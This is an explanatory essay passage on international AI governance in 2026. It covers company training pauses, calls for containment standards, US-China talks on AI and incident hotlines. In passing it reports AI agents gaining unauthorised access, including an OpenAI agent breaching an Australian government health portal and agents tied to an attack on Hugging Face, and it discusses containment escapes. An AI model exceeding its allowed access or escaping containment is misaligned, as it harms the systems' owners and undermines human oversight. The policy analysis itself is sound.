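Inspections can help even if they do not change a state's view of its rival. If they let the state discover cheating early and resume its own work, the worst outcome might improve from 0 to 3, and the state would join if it were more than one-third sure of its rival. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe a severe trade-off in 1946, when inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other side's secrets. If admitting inspectors lowers the state's payoff by one point whatever its rival does, the state again has to be two-thirds sure, as it would without inspections.

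The numbers are also based on the assumption that racing alone is worse than cooperating. A government that sees little danger in AI might value racing alone at 12, because it would gain a decisive advantage. It would then refuse to join however much it trusted its rival, unless other states could punish it. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would value racing alone much less. Better evidence about controllability could therefore help secure an agreement as much as better inspections could.

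### Companies that slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. After an incident in September, it paused training again until 1 October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

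These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without going out of business. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when the danger had passed, and its rivals could keep training. A joint lab would take both decisions away from companies permanently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

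The replies suggest that some companies would welcome a slower race if their rivals slowed too, as expected from the table above. However, the firm promises covered only the evaluators, which burden a company much less than slowing down would. Even all three of Amodei's steps would leave frontier training with private companies, so they are closer to the licensing in CIGI's second tier than to a joint lab.

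### The White House and the scientists

President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The White House accord that six companies signed that month is consistent with this position, since it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. The accord does not reserve any kind of training for particular developers, and it does not bind any government.

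In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. CNA reports that they asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and to keep a register of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to keep such models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight.

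The proposed body resembles the agency in CIGI's scheme but has no laboratory. Companies could still train any model they could contain, and the letter focuses on cyber abilities and leaves out other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. The letter also asks for less than the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which called for a ban and which Hinton and Bengio signed too. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had backed that statement.

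Governments may accept a narrower request more easily, but this one still met resistance. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who regards the recent incidents as engineering failures, did not sign the letter.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said they wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal they could share without much trust. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to add a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House gave no date for opening it and did not say which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για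 περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

The next exchange was due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

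Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) described a broader agreement on safety, but other accounts of the meeting do not confirm this.

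The agreement on military decisions extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits how armed forces use AI, but it would let either country train a model of any size. A joint lab would require both governments to stop their own frontier training, admit inspectors and share authority over the results, and none of the reported agreements includes any of these steps.

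The two governments also seem to want different institutions. China calls the talks an "important pathway" but wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump does not want to share the American lead. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship can support. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which will be an early test of his view.

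### Smaller agreements that could come first

If a joint lab isn't achievable for now, states could begin with agreements that require less trust. The incident channel is the most advanced of these, although it still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, says both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on when to tell each other.

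Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's test, but might not meet Chan's if it caused no serious harm. Triolo's test would give earlier warnings and more practice, but Chan's would reveal less about what each country's models can do.

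A government can only warn a rival about what its own companies have noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government would have had no warning to send before then, even with a perfect hotline.

The shared containment standards the scientists propose would address that weakness by making escapes rarer and easier to detect. They would be useful even if no larger treaty followed, and they could become the licence conditions for CIGI's second tier. The incident register would provide some of the missing evidence about how often containment fails.

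Joint safety research could prepare people to work in a joint lab or inspect other facilities. The American experts of 1946 wanted their authority's inspectors to also be researchers. Inspectors who knew the latest science would be better at recognising violations, and countries might resent their visits less if they also gave useful advice. American and Chinese scientists could start by testing methods of control on older models whose weights are already public, so neither country would have to reveal its best work.

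### Would small steps replace the larger agreement?

Nuclear history supports both sides. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreements (SALT) did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for larger treaties. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan, suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

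But those steps led to limits on national arsenals, never to an international monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the Americans had proposed 11 years earlier. The first SALT agreement came 26 years after the Baruch Plan, by which time both countries had thousands of weapons. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, an agreement that takes even five years to reach could apply to very different systems from the ones its negotiators had in mind.

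Small agreements can also remove the pressure for larger ones. A government with a hotline and voluntary standards can tell worried voters that it has acted. Companies that have paid for evaluators and better containment can argue that a monopoly is no longer necessary, and they may be right if the measures work. But the measures might prevent small, visible incidents without preventing a rare catastrophe, and public concern would then fade while the main risk remained.

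This objection would be strongest if governments were choosing between a hotline and a joint lab. In late 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing was offering a joint lab, so refusing the hotline would not have brought one closer. Governments could instead write the next step into each small agreement. For example, members of an incident register could promise to open talks on licensing if it recorded a set number of serious escapes within a year. They would not have to reach a deal, but they would have to start negotiating while the escapes were still recent.
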